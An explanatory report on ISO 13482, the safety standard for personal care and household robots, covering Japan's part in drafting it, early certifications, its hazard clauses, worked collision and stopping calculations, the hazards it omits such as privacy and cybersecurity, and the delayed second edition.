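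People seeking an award or a good evaluation have reason to exaggerate, and other accounts give Japan a smaller role. Park's trip report describes an ISO team of nine people from eight countries working on personal care robots two years before the NEDO project started. Bostelman credited NIST with suggesting the annex of robot types and drafting risk tables. JARI announced in *生活支援ロボットの国際安全規格 ISO13482 が発行されました* (2014) that project members had led the proposal of a standard built around the three types, and that ISO had adopted Japan's proposal. Virk wrote only that three types "have been defined". These accounts are compatible if American engineers suggested listing the types and Japanese experts supplied much of the content, but they do not support the claim that Japan wrote the standard alone.

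The press sometimes overstated Japan's role too. Tobe (2013), in *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards*, reported that ISO would work from Japanese government criteria for robots that help people walk, use the toilet and get out of bed, and that monitor people with dementia. ISO instead organised the published standard around three broad types of robot.

There is good evidence of who paid, who supplied drafts and who obtained the first certificates, but much less that the wording favours Japanese companies. None of the public accounts identifies a clause that a Japanese robot could meet more easily than an equally safe foreign one. Proving such a bias would require comparing successive drafts with each country's comments, which the public accounts do not include.

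Japan also failed to get some things it wanted. Compulsory tests like those JARI proposed would have given the centre in Tsukuba a large advantage, but they ended up as optional tests in a technical report. METI planned to propose a series of more practical standards to follow ISO 13482, according to its slides on care robots. In 2016 Japan published national standards for three kinds of robot. That year, according to a report to the research agency AMED, a Japan Robot Association official visited the convenor of Working Group 2 and important member countries to promote the standard for wearable robots. Some of the Japanese material may have gone into the second edition of ISO 13482, but Japan did not get the separate parts it wanted.

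The best defence of Japan's influence is that somebody had to supply the missing data, and few other countries had working robots to test. A committee that ignored Japan's results for the sake of national balance would have written a worse standard. Japan's reviewers also recognised the danger of a closed process. In a 2013 government spending review, they asked NEDO to discuss the safety standards openly and to enable Japanese laboratories to test foreign robots.

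National interests can strengthen a standard as well as weaken it. A company that has already paid for expensive tests benefits if its competitors have to pay for them too. Manufacturing costs push the other way. Hirukawa told the panel that companies in the project had protested about SIL 3, a demanding grade of reliability for safety functions, because it would make consumer products too expensive. Some care devices were meant to sell for only 50,000 or 100,000 yen. This is direct evidence that companies worried about the price of safety, but Hirukawa did not say that their protests changed the ISO text.

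A country's investment can also leave gaps. NEDO rejected several proposals for robots that pick up and handle objects because the reviewers doubted that such robots could be made safe. Hirukawa regretted this, since researchers had wanted to study how to test these robots. The project therefore produced data on beds, wheelchairs, exoskeletons and vehicles, but not on robots with arms. Japan's 2016 national standard for mobile robots also covers only those without arms.

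By fiscal 2020, companies were rapidly bringing service robots with arms to market, and manufacturers and consultants were worried about the new risks. The Japan Robot Association planned to spend one year on a Japanese draft of a standard for such robots, a second on an international version and lobbying, and a third on a formal proposal to Working Group 2. A household robot like NEO is useful mainly because of its arms and hands, so the lack of early test data on them probably matters more to its owner than any advantage Japan may have gained in the standard's wording.

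### Did early certification bring sales?

Cyberdyne's sales of HAL rose from 280 million yen in fiscal 2013 to 450 million in fiscal 2014, and certification helped, according to the award nomination. Panasonic had sold about 60 Resyones. These figures are encouraging for young products, but other things changed besides certification.

Cyberdyne had leased about 330 suits to 150 hospitals and other facilities before it received its first certificate. It launched a version for workers in September 2014. Meanwhile, METI budgeted 2.05 billion yen to introduce care robots into nursing facilities and paid half or two-thirds of the cost of making and installing them. No one compared certified robots with similar uncertified ones under the same subsidy, so the effect of the certificates alone is unknown.

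Insurance coverage is a simpler explanation for some later sales. In April 2016 Japan's health ministry changed its guidance so that long-term care insurance could cover walking frames that assist the user uphill and brake downhill. The company RT Works put a new model on sale the following month. Older people on pensions probably care more about an insurer paying most of the bill than about a certificate that few people outside the industry have heard of.

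The wider market fell far short of expectations. The Japanese government had set a sales target of 50 billion yen for nursing-care robots in 2020, according to *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan* (Neumann, 2016). METI and NEDO had forecast a Japanese market of 16.7 billion yen for 2015. But worldwide sales of robots for nursing care and disabled people were only $19.2 million, or about 2 billion yen, in 2016, according to a news report quoted in *The Significance of Robot Safety Standards* (Kurihara, 2018). The categories may not match exactly, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Kurihara blamed high prices, limited demand and a confusing set of competing standards.

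Certification helped at least one company enter a foreign market. According to Honda, when it applied for European approval of its Walking Assist device as a medical product, JQA and the German certifier TÜV Nord drew on the ISO 13482 assessment the device had already passed. This saved some duplicated work, as NEDO had hoped certification would. Even so, NEDO's own evaluators gave the project 3.0 out of 3 for importance and only 1.9 for commercial prospects. In their final report (2014), they warned that proving a robot safe would not by itself persuade people to use it.

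## Which hazards does the 2014 standard cover, and how?

A company that wanted one of those early certificates had to work through clauses 4 to 8 of ISO 13482:2014. ISO devoted most of that text to particular hazards and very little to the assessment manufacturers use to determine which hazards matter.

| Clause | What the manufacturer has to do | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Assess the risks | Under 2 pages |
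| 5 | Deal with each hazard | 28 pages |
| 6 | Make the safety functions reliable enough | 14 pages |
| 7 | Check the result | Under 1 page |
| 8 | Label the robot and write the manuals | 6 pages |

The standard also has five annexes, which list typical hazards and give examples of tasks, markings and operating zones. They are informative, so a manufacturer can use them as guidance but does not have to follow them.

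### Risk assessment

In clause 4, ISO took the general method from ISO 12100 and added eight matters that need particular attention in a personal care robot. The first is the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and the harm a wrong decision could do. Others include differences in users' experience and physical condition, people or pets that jump in front of the robot, unexpected floor surfaces, and uncertainty about the objects a servant robot has to handle.

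Engineers designing a robot to bring people drinks have to consider what happens if it picks up drain cleaner instead of water, or if a cat jumps off the worktop in front of it. For a kitchen robot, according to *Physical AI*, they need to define each harmful event, trace its possible causes, and find signals that would reveal it, along with measurable limits where these apply. A robot can deliver the drink and still be unsafe, for example if it swings its arm past someone's face on the way.

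ISO (2019) explained this approach in its application guide, ISO/TR 23482-2. It wrote that robots' autonomy was "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions, so the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does by itself. A user who operates the robot as intended is not to blame for its decisions. The manufacturer must therefore judge which decisions the robot can safely make alone. This is reasonable for a robot that makes only a few decisions, if its designers can list them all.

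The guide is less clear about robots that change after sale. If somebody alters the software beyond the manufacturer's limits, for example to use a non-medical robot for a medical task, whoever is responsible for the change conducts a new risk assessment. ISO probably had companies in mind, but read literally, the rule could make a family responsible for assessing a task it has taught its own robot.

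### Fifteen groups of hazards

Clause 5 covers the hazards below. The examples are illustrations of what each might mean in a home.

| Clause | Hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Battery charging | A child touches the charging contacts |
| 5.3 | Energy storage and supply | A damaged cable makes the casing live |
| 5.4 | Start-up and restart | The robot starts while its owner is cleaning it |
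| 5.5 | Static electricity | The robot gives someone a shock |
| 5.6 | Robot shape | A finger gets stuck in a gap |
| 5.7 | Emissions | The motors are dangerously loud |
| 5.8 | Electromagnetic interference | A radio transmitter disturbs a sensor |
| 5.9 | Stress, posture and usage | An owner strains their back reaching the controls |
| 5.10 | Robot motion | The robot tips over or runs into someone |
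| 5.11 | Insufficient durability | A brake wears out |
| 5.12 | Wrong autonomous decisions | The robot serves drain cleaner as a drink |
| 5.13 | Contact with moving parts | Hair catches in a joint |
| 5.14 | People's lack of awareness of the robot | A quiet robot comes up behind the cook |
| 5.15 | Environmental conditions | Water gets into the electronics |
| 5.16 | Localisation and navigation errors | The robot mistakes its position and drives off the stairs |

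Motion hazards take up about eight pages, more than any other group. According to BSI's summary, a moving robot should stay stable with a load, stop safely when it senses an obstacle, and keep to a maximum speed that depends on the task.

The standard covers wrong decisions in about one page. BSI describes two aims: to make such decisions less likely, and to reduce the risk that one of them hurts somebody. Its examples are a carrier robot that makes sure its passenger is properly seated before moving, and one that stops only where the passenger can safely get off. An engineer can write the first as a rule and check it with a pressure switch in the seat, but no switch can detect whether an object is safe to hand to a child. For a robot with a learned policy, it is therefore easier to reduce the risk of injury from a wrong decision than to make wrong decisions less likely. For example, a robot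 that cannot open the cupboard where the drain cleaner is kept cannot hand it to a child, even if it wrongly decides to.

ISO wrote that the standard's list of typical hazards is not "all-inclusive". The manufacturer must also look for hazards that arise from the robot's design, use or foreseeable misuse, and cannot ignore a physical danger because the list omits it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that the standard does not cover ethical hazards.

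### Spaces around the robot

A factory can put a fence around a robot, but a home robot has to carry its safety zones with it. ISO defined three, each normally inside the one before:

- The **monitored space** is the area that sensors watch for people, pets and property that need protection. The sensors can be on the robot or fixed to the building.
- In the **safeguarded space**, detecting one of these triggers a safety function. The robot might slow down, change course or limit its force.
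- In the **protective stop space**, the robot has to make a protective stop, which is an orderly halt to protect someone.

The zones can change size as the robot speeds up or extends an arm, but their effectiveness depends on the sensors. *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides by Jacobs from the drafting period, compares some common types. A bumper detects a person only on contact. A laser scanner measures distance in a single plane, so a scanner near the floor could detect a cook's legs but miss a child leaning over the edge of a sofa.

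Engineers also test these sensors on objects that represent people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a standard for driverless industrial trucks that uses two dark cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down. The cylinders reflect only 2% to 6% of the light that hits them, so they are hard to detect and make the test usefully strict, but neither resembles a toddler crawling under a blanket.

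Some tasks, such as helping someone stand up, also require contact, so a robot can't do them if it stops whenever a person comes close. ISO therefore defined "allowed contact" as any touching the manufacturer permits. In the application guide, ISO advises manufacturers to keep intended contact free of pain and discomfort, to plan how the robot takes hold and lets go, and to prevent hard collisions and clamping. ISO also treats slowing down as an alternative to stopping completely in the guide.

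### How reliable is reliable enough?

If a sensor is supposed to stop the arm before it hits someone, the designer has to know how often the sensor, the computer or the brake will fail. Clause 6 covers functions such as stopping, speed control, force control, sensing and stability. It also covers singularities, arm positions where a small movement of the robot's hand can require a joint to move very fast.

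The usual measure of reliability is the performance level (PL), a grade from a to e defined in ISO 13849-1. At PL d, a safety function has on average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and at PL e less than one in ten million. If 100,000 household robots each ran for 1,000 hours a year, PL d would allow up to 100 dangerous failures a year across all of them, and PL e up to 10. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can only cause injury if someone is in the way when it happens.

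The designer chooses a performance level (PL) by considering whether the harm would be irreversible, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The worst answer to all three leads to PL e. If the first two answers are the worst but people could usually get out of the way, PL d is enough.

ISO also set minimum grades for each type of robot. Jacobs's slides reproduce those for person carriers from the draft, and the published figures may differ:

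| Safety function | Small, slow carrier for one standing passenger | All other person carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | d | d |
| Protective stop | c | e |
| Speed control | c | e |
| Avoiding dangerous collisions | Not applicable | e |
| Stability | b, or c if inherently unstable | d, or e if inherently unstable |

Avoiding collisions is the function that matters most in a crowded room, and the standard required the control system for it to reach PL e. The drafters noted, however, that the sensors might not be able to reach that grade. In that case, the manufacturer had to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as was reasonably practicable.

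High grades are expensive, partly because they tend to require duplicate parts. In the two-channel systems that Jacobs describes, the sensors and every part of the control system are duplicated so that a single fault cannot cause an accident. SIL 3, which companies in Japan's project protested about, is equivalent to PL e.

A performance level also measures only how rarely a safety function breaks down. It doesn't cover errors by equipment that is working properly, such as a camera mistaking a sleeping child for a pile of laundry.

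### Can the robot stop in time?

A simple calculation shows why a home robot cannot rely on stopping alone. It uses round numbers for illustration and does not come from ISO 13482. In this example, a 30-kilogram robot, about as heavy as NEO, moves at 0.8 metres per second. It takes 0.3 seconds to react to a person, then brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

The robot travels 0.24 metres before it starts to brake:

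0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

It travels another 0.32 metres while braking:

0.8² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.32

The robot travels 0.56 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking briskly towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in the same time, so the robot has to detect them from at least 2.32 metres away to stop before they meet.

Few kitchens have that much clear floor around the cook, so a protective stop would keep the robot still whenever anyone was cooking. According to *Physical AI*, real calculations also allow for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor responds, so the true distance would be longer.

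Better brakes that slowed the robot at 3 metres per second squared would cut the distance to about 1.25 metres, though a tall robot that brakes this hard may spill what it is carrying or tip over. With the original brakes and 1 metre of clearance, the robot would have to slow to about 0.26 metres per second, a third of its original speed. Even then, a person can run into a robot that is already standing still, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

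### How hard can it hit someone?

A home robot will sometimes touch people by accident, so its designer has to make that contact survivable and preferably painless. The 2014 standard sets no force limits, so the obvious source for them is ISO/TS 15066, the specification for factory robots.

The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the part of the body it hits, and the spring is the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is fully compressed and both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment, the energy lost from the motion is stored in the spring:

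½μv² = F² ÷ 2k

Here v is the speed of approach, F is the peak force, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ is the "reduced mass" of the robot (m_R) and the body part (m_H):

μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

Solving for the force gives F = v√(μk).

For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 140 newtons, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). That limit applies to sustained pressure. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification allows at least twice as much in an impact lasting less than half a second, which gives 280 newtons.

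With a 30-kilogram robot, μ is about 17.1 kilograms. At 0.8 metres per second, the peak force is about 524 newtons, almost double the 280-newton limit. To stay within the limit, the robot can move no faster than about 0.43 metres per second.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Force at 0.8 m/s | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 kg of the robot counts, and the person can move back | 524 N | 0.43 m/s |
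| Half the robot's mass counts, and the person can move back | 418 N | 0.54 m/s |
| All 30 kg counts, and the person is pinned against a worktop | 693 N | 0.32 m/s for a brief impact, 0.16 m/s if the sustained limit applies |

To estimate the force of a collision, ISO/TS 15066 adds the robot's full payload to half the mass of its moving parts. This suits an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a household robot's whole body is moving when it rolls or walks into someone. A heavy load increases the force further. By the same rule, a 30-kilogram robot carrying 25 kilograms would hit the chest with 566 newtons at 0.8 metres per second.

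A home robot could pin someone against a kitchen worktop. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's model has no separate calculation for this case, and recommend treating the body as unable to move. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses a limit of 280 newtons for the first half-second of an impact on the hand and 140 newtons after that. But it is unclear which limit applies to someone who is pinned, because the definitions of brief and sustained contact are inconsistent. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) describes four ways to read them for a short collision with someone who cannot move away.

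### Limits measured on adults

Many of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Exceeding one of these limits would therefore not necessarily injure a healthy adult. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure device, and calculated limits for both impacts and sustained contact. An accident insurer for the woodworking and metalworking industries commissioned those studies.

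None of this helps much with a child. In the formula, a lighter body reduces the force because the robot pushes it away more easily, but the designer would still need to know how stiff a child's chest is and how much force it can bear. The robot may also hit a different part of the body. A toddler's head is about as high as an adult's thigh, and the designer can't use a thigh limit to judge how much force a head can bear.

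Force is also a poor measure of the danger from sharp objects. The same push hurts more when it acts on a smaller area, so Zanella and colleagues recommend adjusting the permitted force to the area of contact. For example, a robot arm with a padded forearm may easily meet the limit but be dangerous when its hand is holding a fork.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots that stop after detecting a collision react too slowly to reduce the initial peak of the impact much. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone. Limiting its speed all the time would make it slow even in an empty room, so some researchers let it move quickly when people are far away and switch to the force limits when someone comes near. This approach fits ISO's safeguarded space well, as long as the sensors detect the person.

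A robot's design can also reduce some of the risk. Jacobs gives the example of Care-O-bot 3, a household robot that offered people things on a tray and kept its arm folded behind its back while they took them. A soft textile cover reduced the effect of any collision.

ISO has since moved the force limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for industrial robot applications. The annex is informative, not mandatory, but another clause now requires companies to measure the forces and pressures of contact, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They also note that Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products for domestic use. A maker of household robots can still use the limits, but under ISO 13482 it has to show that they suit the people in the home.

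### Testing the robot

Clause 7 requires verification, which is evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements, and validation, which is evidence that it meets the requirements for its particular use. A laboratory might verify that a robot stops within 30 centimetres and still find, during validation, that 30 centimetres is too far for a narrow hallway. Clause 8 covers markings and manuals, including warnings about things like maximum loads.

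Most of the practical detail is in ISO/TR 23482-1, the optional test report. It describes tests on a fully charged robot at 10 to 30°C, on a floor with good grip (ISO, 2020). In one test, an engineer checks whether a user could touch a live part by pushing a jointed metal finger into the robot's openings with a force of up to 1 newton. If the jointed finger does not fit, the engineer pushes a straight finger with 20 newtons and then tries the jointed one again. Engineers use smaller probes to check whether a child could touch a live part.

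In collision tests, engineers can replace people with dummies and disconnect the robot's obstacle sensor so that it does not avoid the impact. ISO also describes artificial skin and tissue for studying the damage. Other tests check how far from an obstacle the robot makes a protective stop, whether it finds its way correctly, and how it responds when it loses contact with its remote control or receives commands from two remote controls.

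About twelve pages of the standard cover stability while travelling. In the tests, engineers drive the robot down a slope at full speed, turn it on the slope, run it over steps and send it across a gap. These tests suit wheeled machines, whose behaviour on a given slope should be much the same each time.

By contrast, the tests for autonomous decisions take up about a page, and the only specific one checks whether the robot can identify an object. A robot that can tell a cup from a bottle could pass this test even if it would then hand the bottle to a two-year-old. Assessing learned policies requires much more evidence than these tests provide.

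Different laboratories may also get different results. Laboratories normally check a test method with a round robin, in which they all test the same product and compare results. ISO wrote that formal round robins had been impossible because too few laboratories worldwide could do the tests, and it advised readers to apply the methods with care.

### Panasonic's bed

Panasonic's Resyone was a much simpler machine than a household humanoid. It is an electric care bed, part of which detaches as a reclining wheelchair so that a carer can move someone without lifting them. Even so, its engineers found it very difficult to work out how to design and evaluate a robot that complied with ISO 13482. In *Design and Evaluation of Rise Assisting Bed "Resyone®" based on ISO 13482*, Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami (2015) called it a "conceptual standard" without concrete values. They also found the rules on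 functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions reliable enough, difficult to interpret.

Their criticism is credible because they had already obtained the certificate, so they were not excusing a failure. Still, fixed numbers for collisions would have been little use for a bed whose main dangers include trapping someone and letting them fall, so some freedom to choose the right measurements was helpful.

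Panasonic got part of the missing information from people who would use the product. More than 500 people working in care tried or commented on it during development, according to Kawakami's presentation of December 2014. The company then followed 43 beds in 37 care facilities. Staff worried less about safety than they had before, but they still noticed hazards even though the bed had met the standard. One feared that a resident who had difficulty sitting upright would fall over the low armrest, and another that a large resident's arm would slip off it while the chair was moving.

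Software was the most laborious part of functional safety. In a conference paper, the same three engineers (2014) described a prototype bed whose safety control system contained no software, because developing safety software to the standard took so many working hours. In *離床アシストロボット"リショーネPlus"の安全技術開発* (2018), on the bed's successor, they explained that care robots sell in small numbers and customers want low prices, so a company has little chance of recovering a large initial investment. Panasonic designed a cheaper approach to functional safety for the new model and obtained a certificate for it too. Leaving out the software is possible for a bed that a carer operates by remote control, but not for a robot that has to recognise a child in its path.

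## Which hazards does it leave out, and does the second edition add them?

A robot could meet every requirement of the 2014 standard and still send pictures of its owner's bedroom to a stranger. ISO left out some hazards on purpose and others because nobody had the necessary data. The reason for each omission largely determines whether a new edition can add the hazard.

| Reason | What is missing | What it would take to add it |
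|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Toys, medical devices | Agreement with the committees that deal with them |
| Lack of data | Pain and injury limits for children, older people and pregnant women | New measurements |
| A narrow idea of safety | Privacy, emotional dependence, deception, loss of skills or dignity | Agreement that these are safety matters, and a way to check them |
| Network connections | Cyberattacks, remote operators who can see into the home | Security requirements, many of which already exist for other products |

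### Robots outside the scope

ISO (2014) excluded toys, medical devices, industrial robots, military robots, and robots that fly or travel on water. Working Group 2 cannot add toys to the second edition because ISO limits its parent committee to robotics "excluding toys and military applications".

An exclusion is harmless if another standard deals properly with the same danger, but this does not always happen. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, because a stranger within Bluetooth range could listen to a child through it and talk back. The regulator relied on a law against hidden transmitters, not on a toy safety standard. A four-year-old may well treat a humanoid sold for housework as if it were a toy.

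The scope also overlooks differences between private and public places. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argued in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that ISO had assumed the two present the same hazards. They identified three features of public spaces that the 2014 standard neglects: crowds, social norms such as how close to stand, and people who misbehave towards the robot. They concluded that ISO should either fill these gaps or write a separate standard.

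Their analysis was about robots among pedestrians, but much of it applies at home, which can also be crowded, as at a birthday party, and where children also misbehave. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić and colleagues described children in a Japanese shopping centre who blocked, kicked and hit a robot. The researchers programmed it to move towards adults when abuse seemed likely, which would be less useful at home when children are playing without an adult in the room.

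### People missing from the data

The data have gaps beyond the injury limits that ISO left to later editions. In *Accounting for Diversity in Robot Design, Testbeds, and Safety Standardization* (2023), Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch found that the standard's treatment of leg exoskeletons neglected differences in sex, gender, age and health, so a developer could follow the standard and still produce a device that harms some users.

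They compared the standard with research on exoskeletons rather than using injury records, so their evidence does not show how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, because an exoskeleton pushes on the body through straps and joints, and a fit that is comfortable for one person can strain another person's hip. A household robot that helps someone stand up has a similar problem, and it may have to help several people of very different sizes on the same day.

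### Harm without injury

A robot can harm someone without injuring them. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey warned that robots could reduce older people's contact with other humans, restrict their freedom, and deceive or infantilise them. Loss of ability is easy to overlook because the robot is doing what its owner wants. Someone who no longer walks to the kitchen because a robot brings every cup of tea may gradually lose the strength to walk there.

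In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people at three events in Cambridge to fill in a worksheet about robots that coach people on mental wellbeing. Six visitors to a science festival tried a robot. Twelve people at a conference for women in computer science and four humanities researchers watched a video instead.

The participants worried mainly about psychological and emotional safety, and less about injury. One pointed out that "affection won't be returned". Another thought people might trust the robot too much and give away personal information. Others feared that a bond with a robot could distort how a child learns to form attachments to people.

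This is good evidence of what people worry about, but not of how often robots cause such harm. The sample was small, most participants never met a robot during the study, and the worksheet asked about emotions. Axelsson and colleagues also wrote that the 2014 standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. That is slightly too strong, because the standard has a clause on stress, though it has little to do with attachment.

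At least one company has broken such an attachment. In December 2024 Embodied, an American start-up, announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain to their children why a robot they talked to might soon stop answering. A later update gave owners a way to keep it running, but ISO 13482 did not require one. Experts and regulators in China have called for clear ethical limits on companion robots, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

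### Strangers on the network

A home robot's cameras can record what its owner does, and other people may see the pictures. In December 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a contractor's workers in Venezuela, who labelled images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, had posted some on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that these were special development robots whose users had agreed to share data. Even so, the users probably had not expected strangers to share the pictures online.

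A remote operator may steer NEO through a chore, so the service can involve letting someone see into the home. Even if the operator is careful and well trained and the robot passes every collision test, the family might not know who looked into the bedroom or whether the company kept the video.

Outsiders can also hack into robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw could give someone nearby complete control of a robot, which could then attack other robots within range. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Makris, Finisterre and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches also reported that the G1 sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying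 the operator.

Performance levels offer little protection against attacks, because they limit random breakdowns, which happen a few at a time. An attacker who finds a software flaw can make thousands of robots fail at once, and can choose a moment when people are standing next to them.

Security is also the easiest omission to fix. A European standard for connected consumer products, EN 303 645, already bans shared default passwords and calls for manufacturers to provide a way to report flaws. ISO could refer to rules like these without new research on injuries.

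### What can ethical standards require?

BSI and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes standards, have tried to cover some of the harms that ISO left out.

| Standard | What it contains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 (2016, revised 2023) | Guidance on finding and reducing "ethical hazards", including deception, loss of privacy and addiction to robots | It recommends measures but does not require them |
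| IEEE 7000 (2021) | A process for finding out what people value and turning this into design requirements | A company can follow the process and still make poor choices |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for groups such as users and accident investigators | It does not set the level a particular robot must reach |

BS 8611 applies the familiar method of risk assessment to harms other than injury. A designer using it for Moxie might have identified the sudden loss of a companion as a hazard and planned for owners to run the robot without the company. This is useful advice, but BS 8611 is a guide, so an inspector cannot fail a robot because its designer ignored it.

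IEEE 7000's requirements apply mainly to how a company works. An assessor can check whether the company consulted older people, recorded their concerns about being watched, and traced these concerns to a design decision. The assessor cannot use the standard to prove that the finished robot respects anyone's privacy.

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a product test. For users, level 1 means accessible information about how the robot behaves, while level 3 means the user can ask why the robot just did something and get an immediate explanation. An assessor can check that this function exists, but it is much harder to check that the explanation is correct when the robot uses a learned policy.

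All these standards are voluntary, and a robot can comply with ISO 13482 without meeting any of them. More standards may follow. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE group of over 60 people, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, spent more than a year studying humanoids. The group called for guidelines on how humanoids interact with people, including how to make their behaviour easier to interpret and how to train users.

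### Has ISO published the second edition?

ISO probably has not published it. The revision has moved slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Work begins in Working Group 2 |
| 11 May 2022 | Parallel project for European and German adoption begins |
| 27 August to 19 November 2024 | National bodies vote on the enquiry draft |
| 24 July 2025 | ISO registers the final draft for formal approval |
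| June 2026 | The final draft is still at the same stage |

ISO's European partner listed 22 March 2026 as the date for the adopted version, apparently as a target, but that date passed without publication. In mid-2026 ISO still described the text as a draft in the approval phase, and there is no public record of its release by early December. The 2014 edition therefore appears to be still current, almost thirteen years after its publication.

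The final ballot normally takes weeks, so a wait of nearly a year before June 2026 is strange, and ISO has not publicly explained it. The earlier stages were also slow, taking 44 months from the start of work to registration of the final draft. If ISO counts from November 2021, that exceeds the usual limit of 36 months but is within the 48 allowed with an extension.

ISO's reasons for the revision were partly commercial. In its proposal, ISO wrote that people had little experience of service robots in real use in 2014, and that the first edition had paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot. It added that the requirements did not fully reflect the limits of the market for robot parts. The revision would use manufacturers' experience of certification to produce "realistic" requirements.

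"Realistic" could mean clearer rules, which Panasonic's engineers would have welcomed, or it could mean easier ones. The 2014 drafters already knew that available sensors might not reach PL e, and a new edition could lower the required grade in response. There is no point in requiring a part that nobody sells, but lowering the grade would not make a collision less severe.

### What does the new draft change?

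The most detailed public text of the second edition is the draft that national bodies voted on in 2024, and ISO may have changed it since. ISO widened the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and professional use, so a restaurant's delivery robot and a robot that fetches a glass of water at home would come under the same standard. The drafters also reorganised the text around stationary, mobile and wearable robots. In its application guide, ISO had already considered applying the first edition to all service robots.

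ISO wrote that the draft covers a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within the new scope. This matters a great deal for general-purpose robots. Cleaning robots and lawnmowers stay outside if they have their own IEC standards, but a humanoid that vacuums the floor and also fetches drinks would be covered. The manufacturer still has to state the intended uses, however, so this rule does not address tasks the manufacturer never thought of.

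The draft deals with the missing hazards unevenly:

| Matter | In the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Toys and medical devices | Still excluded |
| Figures for children and older people | A footnote still asks users of some standards to consider whether the data suit them |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | New clause of about one page |
| Mental stress | A clause of about one page |
| Emotional dependence, deception, loss of skills or dignity | No clauses of their own |
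| Carrying people | Requirements removed |

The footnote now applies to the standard on how fast people approach a machine and to a series on body dimensions. None of the draft's annexes is devoted to pain or injury limits. A designer who wants to know how hard a robot may bump into a toddler would probably still have to find the figure elsewhere and justify it.

The new security clause covers data privacy, access rights and stable operation, and a separate clause covers unauthorised use. These are the right subjects for a robot with cameras and a remote operator. But one page is not much room for them, especially as an attack can cause physical harm as well as a loss of privacy.

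ISO considerably expanded the text on functional safety. The draft has separate clauses on judging how severe the harm would be, how probable it is and whether people could avoid it. A mandatory 17-page annex sets out how reliable the safety functions must be, whereas all the annexes to the 2014 edition are informative. Another annex gives a worked example of choosing the required grade of reliability. The added text should help companies that found the first edition hard to interpret, though it is still mainly about equipment breaking down.

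The second edition devotes ten pages to wearable robots and includes an annex on robots that board lifts, but it gives autonomous decisions and actions only about one page, roughly as much as in 2014. That balance made sense for the products on sale when the work began, but it suits an exoskeleton much better than NEO.

### Carrying people and protecting pets

The first edition had requirements for robots that carry a passenger. In the draft, ISO removed them and stated that the standard has no requirements for transporting people, but gave no reason in the foreword. One possibility is that small electric vehicles now have their own standards, since the draft also leaves autonomous cargo vehicles to an IEC standard.

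That may be a sensible place for a ride-on scooter, but it leaves a gap when a general-purpose robot carries someone from the bed to a chair. Other parts of the draft would still apply to the robot's battery, speed and stability, but nothing specific would cover the person being carried. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for hazards that industrial and service robots share. It would not fill the gap because its scope excludes both transporting and lifting people.

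Pets may lose some protection too. In 2014 ISO extended the scope to domestic animals and property "where appropriate". The new scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions either. A sensible designer would still keep the robot from stepping on a pet, partly because someone could trip while trying to rescue it.

### Lee's argument about relationships

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out a more basic source of danger, the interaction between person and robot. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argued that safety depends on both the person and the machine, because a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next. This exchange can be dangerous even when every part of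 the robot works.

An older man with a walking frame might meet a robot in a narrow hallway. The robot slows down, and he takes this as a signal to go first. When he speeds up, the robot detects a faster approach and stops right in front of him. Both reactions are reasonable, but he has to stop suddenly and may fall without the robot touching him.

A crash dummy cannot reproduce this exchange because it does not react to the robot. A person following a script is not much better.

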